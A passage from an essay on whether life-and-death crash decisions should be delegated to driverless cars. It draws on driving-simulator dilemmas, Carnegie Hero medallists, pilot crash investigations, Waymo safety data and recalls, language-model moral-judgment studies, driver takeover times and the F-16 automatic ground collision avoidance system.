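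The design may also have encouraged people to decide by counting. Participants saw one group after another, with little to distinguish them except the number of men. In other trials, they could save people in the road by driving onto the pavement and hitting one man there. About 85 per cent did so to save two people and about 92 per cent to save three or more, even though the man on the pavement could reasonably think he was safe. They may sincerely have believed that numbers matter more than anything else, or thought that the experimenters wanted them to count.

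Not everyone believed that the men in the road would die. The screen went black before each collision, and some participants said afterwards that the car was going too slowly to kill anybody. They had chosen to hit the group and risk injuring several people rather than kill themselves, which is sensible but isn't the choice the researchers had in mind.

A real driver could also have braked. The men came into view 55 metres ahead. At 36 km/h, a driver who took a full second to react and then braked at only 0.41 g would stop in about 22 metres, without hitting anyone or going near the chasm. The dilemma existed only because the researchers had taken away the brakes to force a clear choice and give people time to make it.

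*How does the method change what we measure?* reports two studies that compared virtual reality with questionnaires. Participants found it easier to put themselves in the situation when they saw it from the driver's seat (5.1 out of 7, against 4.2 for a written description), but their choices changed only slightly. The researchers took this as support for earlier experiments in virtual reality. It could equally mean that virtual reality experiments, like questionnaires, largely measure what people think they ought to do when they are in no danger.

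A simulation can therefore show that four seconds is enough for many people to express a preference, and that one second is often too short to do so reliably. To learn whether people act on such preferences when their lives are at stake, we have to look at cases where they have.

### Medal winners who did not stop to think

The Carnegie Hero Fund Commission gives medals to civilians in the United States and Canada who voluntarily take extraordinary risks to save somebody's life. Twelve of the 94 people who received the medal in 2016 died in the attempt, according to *Psychopathy to Altruism*.

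In *Risking Your Life without a Second Thought*, Rand and Epstein (2014) asked whether such people act on impulse or have to overcome an instinct to protect themselves. They collected press interviews in which 51 medallists explained why they had acted, and compared them with 50 statements by people describing a time when either intuition or careful reasoning had served them well. Online participants rated the statements from 1 (intuitive and fast) to 7 (reasoned and slow). The researchers also used software to search each statement for words about holding back, which they treated as a sign of deliberation.

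| Statements | Average rating | Share with words of restraint |
|---|---|---|
| 51 medallists | 2.61 | 13.5% |
| 25 people who followed their intuition | 2.84 | 8% |
| 25 people who reasoned carefully | 6.23 | 40% |

The medallists sounded as if they had followed their intuition. One of them, Christine Marty, a 21-year-old student who had rescued a 69-year-old from a car in a flash flood, said she was thankful she had been able to "act and not think about it."

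Rand and Epstein also checked whether the medallists had simply lacked time to think. They asked another 106 people to read descriptions of the rescues and estimate how long each rescuer had before it would have been too late. In 36 of the 51 cases, the typical estimate was at least a minute. Medallists who had longer did not describe their decisions as any more deliberate. If the medallists described their thinking accurately, most of them had time to consider the danger but acted without doing so.

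The medallists who say they acted without thinking may be wrong. People remember frightening events imperfectly, and journalists choose which interviews to print, as the researchers acknowledge. "I didn't think" is also a modest answer to a reporter who has just called you a hero. Another medallist, Kermit Kubitz, fought a man he had seen stab a 15-year-old girl in a bakery. Kubitz put it down to instinct but also remembered thinking that the man could kill him, so he seems to have known the risk even though he acted quickly.

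The study also includes only people who went to help. Someone whose first instinct was to run away did not receive a medal, so we cannot learn from these interviews whether most people's instincts are generous. Most of the medallists also had far more time to act than the driver on the hillside does. And the Commission gives no medal to a rescuer who was responsible for the victim's safety, whereas the driver's own car endangers the children.

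### Pilots and their investigators

Critics of delegation often cite the pilot who steers away from houses, and that pilot is a closer match for the driver. Investigators can often reconstruct a pilot's last seconds from recordings, and their findings do not always agree with the first newspaper reports.

In February 2015, TransAsia Airways flight 235 struck a road viaduct in Taipei and fell into a river, killing 43 people. Newspapers praised the captain for steering between tall buildings. Taiwan's Aviation Safety Council later found that one engine had stopped producing thrust shortly after take-off, and that the captain had then shut down the working one. The aircraft stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift, and the crew never regained control. A pilot has little control over where a stalled aircraft goes, so it may well have missed the buildings by luck.

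Flight Lieutenant Jon Egging, a member of the Royal Air Force's Red Arrows display team, died in August 2011 when his jet crashed near Bournemouth after a display. Witnesses believed that he had guided it away from houses. A military inquiry concluded that the forces on his body in a tight turn had probably brought him close to losing consciousness. If so, he was in no condition to decide where the jet would crash.

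In July 2025, a Bangladesh Air Force jet on a training flight crashed into a school in Dhaka. More than thirty people died, most of them children. The armed forces said the pilot, Towkir Islam, who was also killed, had done everything he could to take the aircraft away from populated areas. That November, a government commission blamed pilot error and said he had lost control. This finding neither confirms nor rules out that he tried to turn away from the buildings.

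This shows how readily people see a sacrifice in a crash before anyone has examined the evidence, though it is no reason to think less of these men.

There is sometimes evidence that a pilot stayed with a failing aircraft to protect people on the ground. In January 2022, a South Korean fighter pilot, Shim Jung-min, got into trouble soon after taking off from Suwon. He announced that he was ejecting, but he was still on board when the aircraft hit a hillside about ten seconds later. The air force's investigators concluded from the flight recorder that he had held on to the controls to avoid nearby houses. They had reason to want to honour one of their own pilots, and a flight recorder is better evidence of what a pilot did with the controls than of why he did it. Still, Shim had an ejection seat and several seconds to use it, so if the investigators are right, he gave up a real chance of surviving.

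### Whether an instinctive act is one's own

Shim had about ten seconds, and many of the medallists had a minute or more. A driver with a second or two can hardly deliberate, so if he gives his life for the children, he will have to do it by instinct. Defenders of delegation may say that an instinctive act is no more his decision than a sneeze, so he loses nothing when software acts instead.

This argument is hasty, because people do many things without thinking that are still their own actions. A father who catches his daughter as she falls off a wall has not considered the alternatives, but we would not say that the catch merely happened to him. He has spent years looking after her, and he reaches out because she matters to him.

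People can even train their instincts. *Situational awareness and situational heroism* examines the testimony of men who confronted the attacker near London Bridge in 2019. One of them, Frost, had seen violence and bullying while growing up in South Africa and had taught himself to "override" his fear when somebody else was in need. He had been preparing for years by the time of the attack, when he had only moments to act. Another, Gallant, who was serving a sentence for an earlier attack, told a parole board that his actions at London Bridge had been "more instinctive and selfless" than that crime. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but it is striking that he offered instinct as evidence of what sort of man he had become.

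Rand and Epstein offer a less flattering explanation of such instincts. They argue that helping friends, relatives and colleagues usually benefits the helper in the long run, so it becomes automatic, and people then sometimes help at extreme personal risk and with nothing to gain. On this view, a rescuer might be applying a habit where it does not fit. But the habit is still part of her character, and if she looks back and is glad that she acted, it hardly matters that she first learned to help people because it was useful to her.

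A better test of whether an act is someone's own is whether it depends on what he cares about. Suppose a driver steers off a cliff to avoid a child but would have driven straight through a cardboard box. If he also saw the drop, he was responding to the child's life and to the risk to his own, even though he had no time to put this into words. Another driver, whose crash could look identical from outside, might have swerved just as sharply for the box, or not have noticed the cliff. He flinched, and by Heathwood's definition he did not sacrifice himself, because he did not know what he was giving up.

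The Osnabrück results suggest that some quick acts would pass this test. Even with one second to respond, participants avoided the obstacle in 88 per cent of the trials where the other lane was clear, so most of them were responding to what was in front of them. But choosing a clear lane is much simpler than deciding whether to die for somebody, and the participants expected to have to make a choice.

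An instinctive sacrifice may be the driver's own act because it comes from the character he has formed over the years. If so, a sacrifice can be his even if he isn't driving in the last two seconds, which strengthens the case for letting owners volunteer in advance.

Nobody has counted how many drivers make this choice, but it must be very rare, because the driver has to be paying attention, see a way to take the danger on himself, and have enough time for steering to make a difference. Acts that researchers class as extraordinary altruism are also rare. *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns* puts them at fewer than one per two million Americans a year, although most people never face an occasion for one.

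In most emergencies, the driver will be too late, too startled or too distracted to use his right to decide. A critic of delegation can fairly reply that a right may be valuable even if hardly anyone uses it. Few people ever need a jury trial, but they would still object to losing the right to one. Unlike jury trials, though, human driving may put other people's children at risk.

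## How predictable and consistent machines have proved

In the invented hillside example, a hundred cars that braked promptly killed fewer children than a hundred human drivers. Waymo's driverless taxis have now driven far enough for researchers to compare their crashes with those of human drivers.

### Crashes per mile

For years, American companies had to report almost any contact between a driverless car and something else, whereas human drivers often don't report minor scrapes. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) tried to make crash reports for the two comparable. Their study, submitted to a journal, comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund. They read accounts of 736 crashes on public roads between July 2021 and December 2024 and judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported 159 of them to the police.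 Of those, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver.

The study's human benchmark was police-reported crashes in the urban areas where Waymo operated, excluding freeways, which its driverless cars did not yet use. Waymo's cars had covered about 50 million miles and human drivers about 222 billion. Other companies publish little or nothing about their mileage, so the study gives no crash rate for them.

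| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Waymo's rate divided by humans' (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| Someone injured, nobody killed | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |
| Hit the vehicle in front | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Hit from behind | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
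| Involved a pedestrian | 1 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.24 (0.03–1.69) |
| Involved a cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |

Waymo's advantage is clear for crashes overall and for injuries. There were so few crashes involving pedestrians and cyclists that the intervals for them include 1, which would mean no difference.

Waymo's own comparison, which covers 271.3 million miles up to June 2026, estimates that its cars had 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than average drivers would have had over the same distance. It puts crashes with serious injuries or deaths 95 per cent lower, at about 3 instead of 58. Seven crashes injured a pedestrian, compared with an expected 93, and nine injured a cyclist, compared with 65. The company has an obvious interest in these results, but it publishes the data behind them, and its researchers have described the method in a peer-reviewed journal. *Comparison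 of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), published there, reported 96 per cent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions over 56.7 million miles, with an interval of 87 to 99 per cent. The cars were not significantly worse than people in any of eleven types of crash.

Overall, the insurers' institute found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes and Waymo 82 per cent, but the two used very different benchmarks for human drivers. In San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues counted 1.27 human injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo's figure is 6.71. Waymo adds an estimate of crashes not reported to the police, and gives more weight to the busy districts where its taxis do most of their driving. It also counts more crashes by its own cars in that city, 0.67 per million miles against the institute's 0.31. Even in the comparison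 least favourable to the cars, which sets Waymo's count of its own crashes against the institute's count of human ones, they crash at about half the human rate.

Another difficulty is that nobody was on board in 31 of the 64 crashes, so there were fewer people to hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a preprint that compares the kinds of crash rather than their frequency, found that 28 per cent of driverless crashes injured someone, compared with 66 per cent of those involving human drivers. When the driverless car had a passenger, the figure was 44 per cent. Empty cars therefore accounted for about 42 per cent of the gap in injury rates. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes in which an airbag went off in any vehicle also fell by 82 per cent. This is a good answer, since a crash hard enough to set off an airbag would often have hurt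 somebody.

The human benchmark also includes drunk, distracted and reckless drivers. Teoh and colleagues defend including them because the benchmark then reflects how people actually drive. Researchers cannot easily compare the cars with careful drivers alone, because nobody records how many miles sober and attentive people drive.

Waymo's cars have not yet driven enough miles for a separate comparison of deaths, as the company itself says. At the human rate, they would have been in about one fatal crash over the institute's 50 million miles. They were in none, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had a one in three chance of the same result.

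### Why these figures say little about dilemmas

A dilemma will probably be counted as a crash whichever way the car resolves it. The federal reports behind both comparisons record only the worst injury in a crash, not how many people suffered it. The car on the hillside would add one fatal crash whether it went over the cliff and killed its passenger or stayed on the road and killed all three children. Engineers could therefore switch every car from one rule to the other without changing the published crash rate.

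Most of the reported crashes didn't involve much of a choice either. In 429 of the 736, the automated car was standing still beforehand. Teoh and colleagues thought that the car was the main contributor in five of the 64 more serious Waymo crashes and might have been in another five.

The figures support the German Commission's hope that engineers can prevent many emergencies. But a company could halve its crashes and still have a bad rule for the rest, so we have to look at particular cases to find out what a car does in an emergency.

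### Braking for a child

In January 2026, a Waymo taxi hit a nine-year-old who ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. According to Waymo's account in Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026), the car detected the child immediately and slowed from 17 mph to less than 6 mph before the collision. The child had minor injuries. Two federal agencies opened investigations.

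Waymo says that an attentive human driver would have hit the child harder, which is plausible. If the car braked as hard as the one in the hillside example, it needed about 0.7 seconds and 3.6 metres to slow as much as it did. A driver who began to brake half a second later would have travelled further than that before braking, and so would have hit the child at the full 17 mph.

But the same arithmetic supports a criticism of the car. Braking that slowed the taxi from 17 mph to 6 mph would have stopped it completely from just under 16 mph, so it would not have touched the child if it had been going only slightly more slowly when it started to brake. A careful driver might have slowed down anyway beside a school, with a parked SUV blocking her view. The morally important decision was how fast to pass the SUV, since on Waymo's account the car then simply braked, as Davnall would have it do.

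Researchers can reconstruct a less serious emergency more exactly, because Waymo's cars record the positions of surrounding vehicles ten times a second and the company has released some of this data. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) used it to replay a case in which another driver moved into the lane in front of a Waymo car and then braked sharply.

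| Moment | Gap between the cars | Relative speed | Time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other car starts to change lanes | 12.0 m | The other car is faster | None |
| It crosses into the Waymo's lane | 7.6 m | The Waymo closes at 3.0 m/s | 2.5 s |
| It completes the move, 2.5 seconds after starting | 5.0 m | The Waymo closes at 4.4 m/s | 1.1 s |
| Three seconds later | 5.5 m | About equal | More than 3 s |

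The time to collision is how long the cars would take to hit each other if neither changed speed. It fell to 1.1 seconds before the Waymo slowed enough to restore a safer margin. This record covers both vehicles throughout the emergency, whereas an ordinary crash recorder covers only its own car. Such a record would help an investigator establish what a driverless car did on the hillside, but the investigator would also need access to the car's internal estimates to explain why the software chose that path.

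### One fault in a whole fleet

Drivers in the United States must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo taxi in Atlanta drove past one. NHTSA opened an investigation the next month. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so the agency thought it very likely that others had already done the same.

The fault lay in software that Waymo had introduced on 20 August, according to CarComplaints' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*. The software could make a car slow down or stop for a school bus and then drive on. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* reports that in one of them, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Waymo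 pointed out that nobody had been hurt.

Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses after a software update meant to fix the fault, although defenders of delegation expect engineers to correct a fault like this everywhere at once. Five of the 19 violations came after Waymo wrote to the school district on 5 November to reassure it about software updates, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Waymo finished updating the affected cars on 17 November and formally recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. Most of the incidents that the agency identified happened after the update, according to NHTSA's *Effectiveness of recall remedy for Waymo AVs passing stopped school buses*, so in November 2026 the agency opened a new inquiry into whether the remedy had worked. Waymo told Reuters that it had made significant improvements and had received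 no citations since March (*US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026).

Two other recalls soon followed, each of them covering nearly 4,000 vehicles.

| Recall | Vehicles | What the car might do |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Pass a stopped school bus |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slow down for a flooded road but still drive into it |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Enter a freeway construction zone closed to traffic |

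Regulators estimated that every vehicle in the May recall had the defect, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026). The defenders' argument was stronger in that case. The first incident involved an empty car on 20 April, and Waymo tightened its bad-weather restrictions across the fleet the same day. Construction zones took longer to address. By June, Waymo cars had entered closed zones at least 13 times, six in Phoenix and seven in San Francisco, and the company kept them off freeways while it worked on a solution.

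Crash statistics don't count all the harm that faults can cause, such as a patient's death after a driverless car delays an ambulance. In July 2026, the head of NHTSA, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to the industry about a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles getting in the way of emergency services. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) quotes his complaint that cars had blocked ambulances and failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones.

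These cases also show that shared software does little to guarantee consistency. If a car stops for one bus and drives past another in the same position, it treats like cases differently, even though every car runs the same code. Driving past is especially dangerous when the car has stopped first, because a child may take the stop as a sign that she can cross. The recalls establish that the cars can share a weakness, not that they behave consistently.

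All of this is compatible with the low crash rates. Waymo's cars can be much safer than people on average and still be worse than most people at recognising a closed road. Parents of children on a school bus can't tell from an average whether the car behind the bus has the fault.

### Language models and crash dilemmas

Staging thousands of real dilemmas for driverless cars would be unethical, but researchers can describe them to language models, the software behind chatbots. Such models do not steer most driverless cars, so their answers do not predict what a driverless car would do. The answers are useful mainly for testing whether software that has learned from examples applies the same values each time.

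*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) used 10,000 crash scenarios in the style of the Moral Machine experiment. The scenarios varied nine factors, including the age, sex and social status of the possible victims. The paper measured how far each model's average preferences were from those of human participants. An average can hide a lot of inconsistency. A model that spares the child in 80 cases out of 100 matches people who do the same, even if it would spare the child in a different 80 when given the same cases again.

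*Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) tested the consistency of individual answers by swapping the order in which a model read the two options. A model scored 1 if it always saved the same party regardless of order, and 0 if it always chose the first option or always the second. Models with lower scores also tended to save fewer lives, as one would expect if the order sometimes led them to save one person instead of a group. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) described the passenger in a car as either the model itself or somebody else, and sometimes added relatives or colleagues.

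*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), a study of everyday conflicts that did not involve cars, reports that telling the same story from another person's point of view changed 24.3 per cent of verdicts. Superficial rewording changed 7.5 per cent, which is hardly evidence of sensitivity to wording, since the models' verdicts varied in 4 to 13 per cent of cases when the researchers repeated the same question. The changes from point of view were concentrated in morally ambiguous cases, and the hillside is certainly one. A model might favour the passenger when it reads his account and the children when it reads their parents'.

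The stability of the answers can also depend on the model. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) compared models from four companies and found that they shared a strong preference for care and fairness. Their preferences were not robust when the form of the test changed, though some models were much steadier than others. These models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

Jang's study of crashes is a more recent example. It gave Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model made by Anthropic, an explicit rule for deciding from written reports whether a reasonable person would have told the police. When Jang edited details that the rule said to ignore, such as the company's name, the model's answer changed in about 18 per cent of cases. The model also recognised only 7 of the 26 crashes in which, judging by the damage, the driverless car had struck the other vehicle, apparently because the companies'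 own descriptions influenced it.

Reading reports is a different task from driving, but both depend on recognising the relevant facts. A rule cannot make cars consistent if their software recognises those facts only some of the time. Their consistency in choosing between lives is therefore still unproven. Testing it would require running the software that actually drives the cars through repeated simulations in which only irrelevant details changed.

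### Whether other drivers can predict the cars

Early driverless cars stopped when the drivers behind them did not expect it. If this were still a serious problem, other drivers should hit Waymo's cars from behind more often than they hit each other. Teoh and colleagues found that they hit Waymo's cars 40 per cent less often, although the margin of error just includes no difference. Waymo's own figures also show fewer front-to-rear crashes with injuries than expected, 88 compared with 169. This reduction is smaller than for most other types of crash, and front-to-rear crashes now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

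Jang looked for signs that abrupt stops were to blame. There were none in rear-end collisions, where the driverless car was already stationary in 52 per cent of cases and the human-driven car in 65 per cent. But in sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, 65 per cent of the driverless cars were stationary, compared with 6 per cent of human-driven ones. Perhaps some drivers misjudged a car that had stopped where they expected it to keep moving.

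People who learn to predict a cautious car may take advantage of it. Lin expected drivers to cut in front of driverless cars, and Alhuraish and colleagues found some evidence that they do. In the cases they identified in Waymo's recordings, drivers left a median gap of 7.58 metres when moving in front of a Waymo (706 cases) and 9.57 metres when moving in front of another human-driven vehicle (3,172 cases). The difference remained when the researchers compared only cases where the vehicle behind was travelling at 40 to 65 km/h.

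They suggest that some drivers deliberately exploit the Waymo, which will not speed up to keep them out. Others may have learned that it brakes reliably, so that a shorter gap is reasonable. The data fit deliberate exploitation less well than the researchers imply. They treat the other driver's higher speed as a sign that he expects the Waymo to give way. But in 91.4 per cent of cases, the driver cutting in was going at least as fast as the Waymo, so the gap was not shrinking when he entered the lane. A short gap is less dangerous when the car in front is pulling away. Gaps of less than 5 metres were also rarer in front of the Waymo, at 9.1 per cent compared with 14.4 per cent.

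Other evidence is mixed too. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) summarises one study in which only moderate and aggressive drivers became more aggressive around automated cars, and another which argued that drivers' reactions depend on how much they trust the technology, not on how the car drives. *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues, 2026) found that people in a driving simulator accelerated differently depending on whether an automated car yielded, refused to yield or adapted to them. This suggests that drivers do form expectations of automated cars from how the cars behave.

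So far, exploitation seems to do little harm. The typical Waymo slowed by 2.4 km/h in the two seconds after another car cut in, compared with 1.4 km/h for a typical human-driven vehicle. These studies concern drivers, so they don't test Sparrow and Howard's prediction that pedestrians will learn to step out whenever they like. Waymo has had few crashes with people on foot, so if pedestrians have begun to do this, it has not yet led to many injuries.

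The evidence that machines are predictable, at least in ordinary traffic, is therefore stronger than the evidence that they make consistent moral choices. Drivers seem to have learned that a Waymo will usually make room for them, and they run into Waymos no more often than into each other. People have had less reason to rely on Waymos around school buses and emergency vehicles. They have no experience of how one would act in a dilemma, because they cannot tell from thousands of harmless lane changes whether a car would leave the road to spare a child.

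## Whether a human override keeps the decision with the person

Many people would accept a machine if they could take over from it. A passenger might ride in a car on this condition even if he couldn't tell whether it would leave the road to spare a child. But being able to take over gives him power over an emergency only if he notices the danger, understands it and can still do something about it. If he can, the override seems to answer the argument from disempowerment, because the machine decides only for as long as he lets it. Otherwise, he may get the blame for a decision he never had a chance to make.

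### Taking back the wheel

Lin cites simulator experiments in which drivers needed up to 40 seconds to regain awareness of the road, depending on what they had been doing, such as reading or napping. In a typical accident, they have one or two seconds.

Newer figures look more encouraging at first. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on how drivers take over from Level 3 cars. Across 520 cases in published research, drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds to take over, though individual studies' averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In 1,143 cases from four manufacturers, the average was 1.14 seconds.

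These figures measure something different from Lin's, so the two do not conflict. Liang and colleagues measure the time from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate input, which researchers usually define as a small turn of the wheel or pressing the brake pedal a tenth of the way. Drivers can do either long before they know what is around them or why they need to take over.

| Measure | Seconds | Distance covered at 50 km/h |
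|---|---|---|
| Average first input, manufacturers' cases | 1.14 | 16 m |
| Average first input, published research | 2.72 | 38 m |
| Slowest average in any one study | 19.79 | 275 m |
| Longest time to regain awareness, cited by Lin | 40 | 556 m |

If the car on the hillside was travelling at 50 km/h when it detected the children 30 metres ahead and handed control to its driver, it would reach them before the average driver in the published research had touched the controls. A driver who responded in 1.14 seconds and then braked as hard as the car can would stop with less than half a metre to spare. If he braked only as hard as the drivers in Riexinger and Gabler's crash recordings, he would hit the children at about 32 km/h. The car could have stopped by itself in 21 metres, so in this version of the case the handover creates the danger.

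The slowest drivers can also take many times longer than the rest, which an average doesn't show. Liang and colleagues therefore want cars to predict how long a particular driver will need and add a margin. They warn against asking drivers to take over much too early, since drivers may treat the request as a false alarm. This could work well when a car is nearing the end of a motorway, but no car can give a long warning of a child who has only just appeared.

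Some cars give hardly any warning even of their own limits. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) describes tests of two real cars in situations where their steering systems could not keep them in lane. One car's takeover request came an average of 0.56 seconds before it left the lane, and the other's came 0.47 seconds before. *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* describes a study of drivers who had been asleep. Its simulated car gave much more time: it raised the driver's seat, gave him thirty seconds to take over and then came to a standstill. That procedure is sensible for waking a driver, but it does not help the children on the hillside.

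Drivers using Level 2 automation ought to do better, since they are supposed to be watching the road. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 recordings of 364 drivers taking over from such systems on real roads. In 2,031 of the cases they analysed, the car was still closing on the vehicle in front when the system switched off. In 78.5 per cent of those, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the driver took over than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the danger peaked on average about 1.2 seconds after they took over.

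This does not show that the drivers made things worse, because the gap was already shrinking, braking takes time to have an effect, and nobody knows what the system would have done if they had left it on. But an emergency that lasts only a second or two may be over before the driver's braking makes much difference.

Wang and Zhou also found evidence in favour of the override. They built a model of human braking from what drivers did after taking over, and applied it to the moments before. Drivers were more likely to take over when the car was closing in on the vehicle ahead more sharply than the model predicted a person would. In ordinary traffic, people seem to use the override to apply their own standards, such as how late to brake. Drivers face these decisions on every journey, but may never face a life-and-death dilemma.

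The participants in *Willingness to take responsibility* mostly took over when their car was about to sacrifice them, but they had learned beforehand what the car would do. A real driver would first have to work that out.

### Overruling, compulsion and lost skills

The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving wanted manufacturers to design highly automated cars that almost never need to hand over control abruptly and can reach a safe condition in an emergency without the driver's help. It pointed out that abrupt handovers would also defeat the purpose of the technology, since a driver who might have to take over at any second could never relax.

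The Commission also wanted it to be clear at every moment who was in control, and wanted cars to record each handover. This protects the driver as well as other people. If a car returned control half a second before a crash, the record would show that the driver had hardly any time to react.

A separate question is whether drivers should be free to take over when nothing is wrong. The Commission asked whether they might have a duty not to drive if the car is safer, or whether a human should keep the final responsibility until accidents can be ruled out. It did not choose between these positions, but it warned against a state that tries to remove every unreasonable choice from its citizens' lives. It was also wary of schemes that only look voluntary, such as insurance that charges people according to how they drive.

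The Commission distinguished between machines that remind people to do something and those that force them to. It accepted that a car may tell a tired driver to take a break, but was much more critical of one that refuses to start until he has had one. It compared this to forcing medicine on a patient, but a patient who skips her tablets mostly harms herself, while a driver who falls asleep may kill somebody else. An exhausted driver whose car will not start can still rest, walk or call a taxi, and is prevented only from endangering other people.

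The Commission's sixth rule calls it ethically questionable to make automated driving compulsory, whether by law or in practice, if that reduces a person to "a mere network element". People could lose the override without any law against it, for example if insurers made manual driving too expensive for most of them.

Sparrow and Howard thought that human driving should become illegal once machines are safer. North Dakota University System's *When Safer Than Average Human Drivers* argues more narrowly that people whose driving is unusually dangerous, because of illness, age or inexperience, could have a moral duty to use driverless cars, while average drivers remain free to choose. The duty would arise only if the technology greatly reduced a serious risk to others, no clearly better alternative existed, and using it did not burden the driver too much. The article accepts that driverless cars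 are not yet reliable enough.

This is fairer than a general ban, since it restricts the people who impose the most risk. It would be less fair if officials identified them by group, because a careful eighteen-year-old would lose the right to drive because others of that age are reckless. A general requirement would also be hard to pass if public opinion stays as the article describes it. In a survey by City, University of London, only 18 per cent of people were comfortable with driverless cars that were as safe as the average driver.

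A driver who has the right to take over may still lose the ability to do so. The Commission observed that skills such as driving and surgery need constant practice, and that people who have lost them can no longer act autonomously. It cited the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that engineers automate the easy parts of a job and leave the operator with whatever they could not automate. The operator then gets less practice and has to deal with harder situations. For example, a driver may have to take over in a snowstorm after six months without driving.

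The North Dakota University System article goes further and warns that Level 4 and Level 5 cars would make people worse at making decisions in general, which it calls infantilising them. It presents no evidence that this happens to passengers, and long-term train commuters do not seem to have become worse at running their lives. The narrower worry about driving skill is much more plausible. The Commission proposed that learners should be taught and tested on how to use automated systems, but a single test at eighteen would not keep anyone in practice. Regular simulator training might, although few private drivers seem likely to agree to it.

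### How a fighter takes over from its pilot

In some fighter aircraft, the software overrides the pilot instead, to stop pilots flying undamaged aircraft into the ground when they are disoriented, distracted or unconscious. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such crashes account for 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths. The company developed the software, called the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, with the US Air Force and NASA, and the Air Force began using it on the F-16 in 2014.

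Suplisson (2015), in *Optimal Recovery Trajectories for Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto GCAS)*, explains how the system works. In simplified form, the software goes through these steps again and again during the flight:

1. It predicts the path the aircraft would take if it began a recovery.
2. It compares that path with a stored map of the ground, adding a safety margin.
3. It works out how much time is left before the recovery would come too late.
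4. If more than 1.5 seconds are left, it leaves the pilot alone.
5. Once that limit has passed, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity until the aircraft is clear of the ground.

The system then gives control back to the pilot, according to Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery*. The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which explains the same design for small aircraft, adds that such a system should do nothing if its sensor readings can't be trusted, because a mistaken recovery could fly the aircraft into the ground.

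The 1.5-second limit came from tests in 1997, in which pilots triggered the same recovery at lower and lower altitudes and rated how anxious they felt each time. The engineers used the ratings to find the point at which an alert pilot would feel he had to pull up. The software waits until that point has passed, so if it acts, the pilot has presumably failed to notice the danger or cannot respond. Its designers ranked "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and preventing collisions third.

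A system that only warns the pilot has to do so early enough for him to react, so it will sometimes interrupt a pilot who has everything under control. An automatic system reacts faster than he can, so it can wait longer before intervening. In 1995, an undetected fault made the automated bombing system in a test aircraft start a rolling dive from 500 feet. The collision avoidance system pulled the aircraft out with 290 feet to spare. The pilot reacted half a second later, and according to Suplisson, that delay would have taken him 185 feet below the ground.

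The pilot can refuse the recovery, but the designers made it hard for him to disrupt one by accident. NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, records that test pilots could at first override the system at any time. In testing, a slight push in the wrong direction for 0.3 seconds made the aircraft lose hundreds of feet of height, so the engineers stopped the pilot from rolling the aircraft or turning its nose sideways during a recovery. He could still pull up harder, within limits, or cancel the recovery by pressing a switch at the base of the control stick or pushing the stick with 19 pounds of force.

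This switch separates deliberate choices from startled reactions about as well as any control could, because a startled pilot will probably not press it. A pilot with a reason to stay low still can. In an equipped aircraft, a pilot who wanted to hold a failing jet away from houses, as investigators believed Shim Jung-min did, could turn the system off.

In December 2026, Lockheed Martin credited the system with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* puts the figures at 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. One of the pilots saved was a student who passed out in a turn of more than 8 g and fell from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet while his instructor called to him over the radio.

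Both organisations helped develop the system, and some of these pilots might have survived without it. But an unconscious pilot in a steep dive has little chance of surviving, and the FAA VAIL Project says that no F-16 had crashed this way in the more than eight years since the Air Force installed the system.

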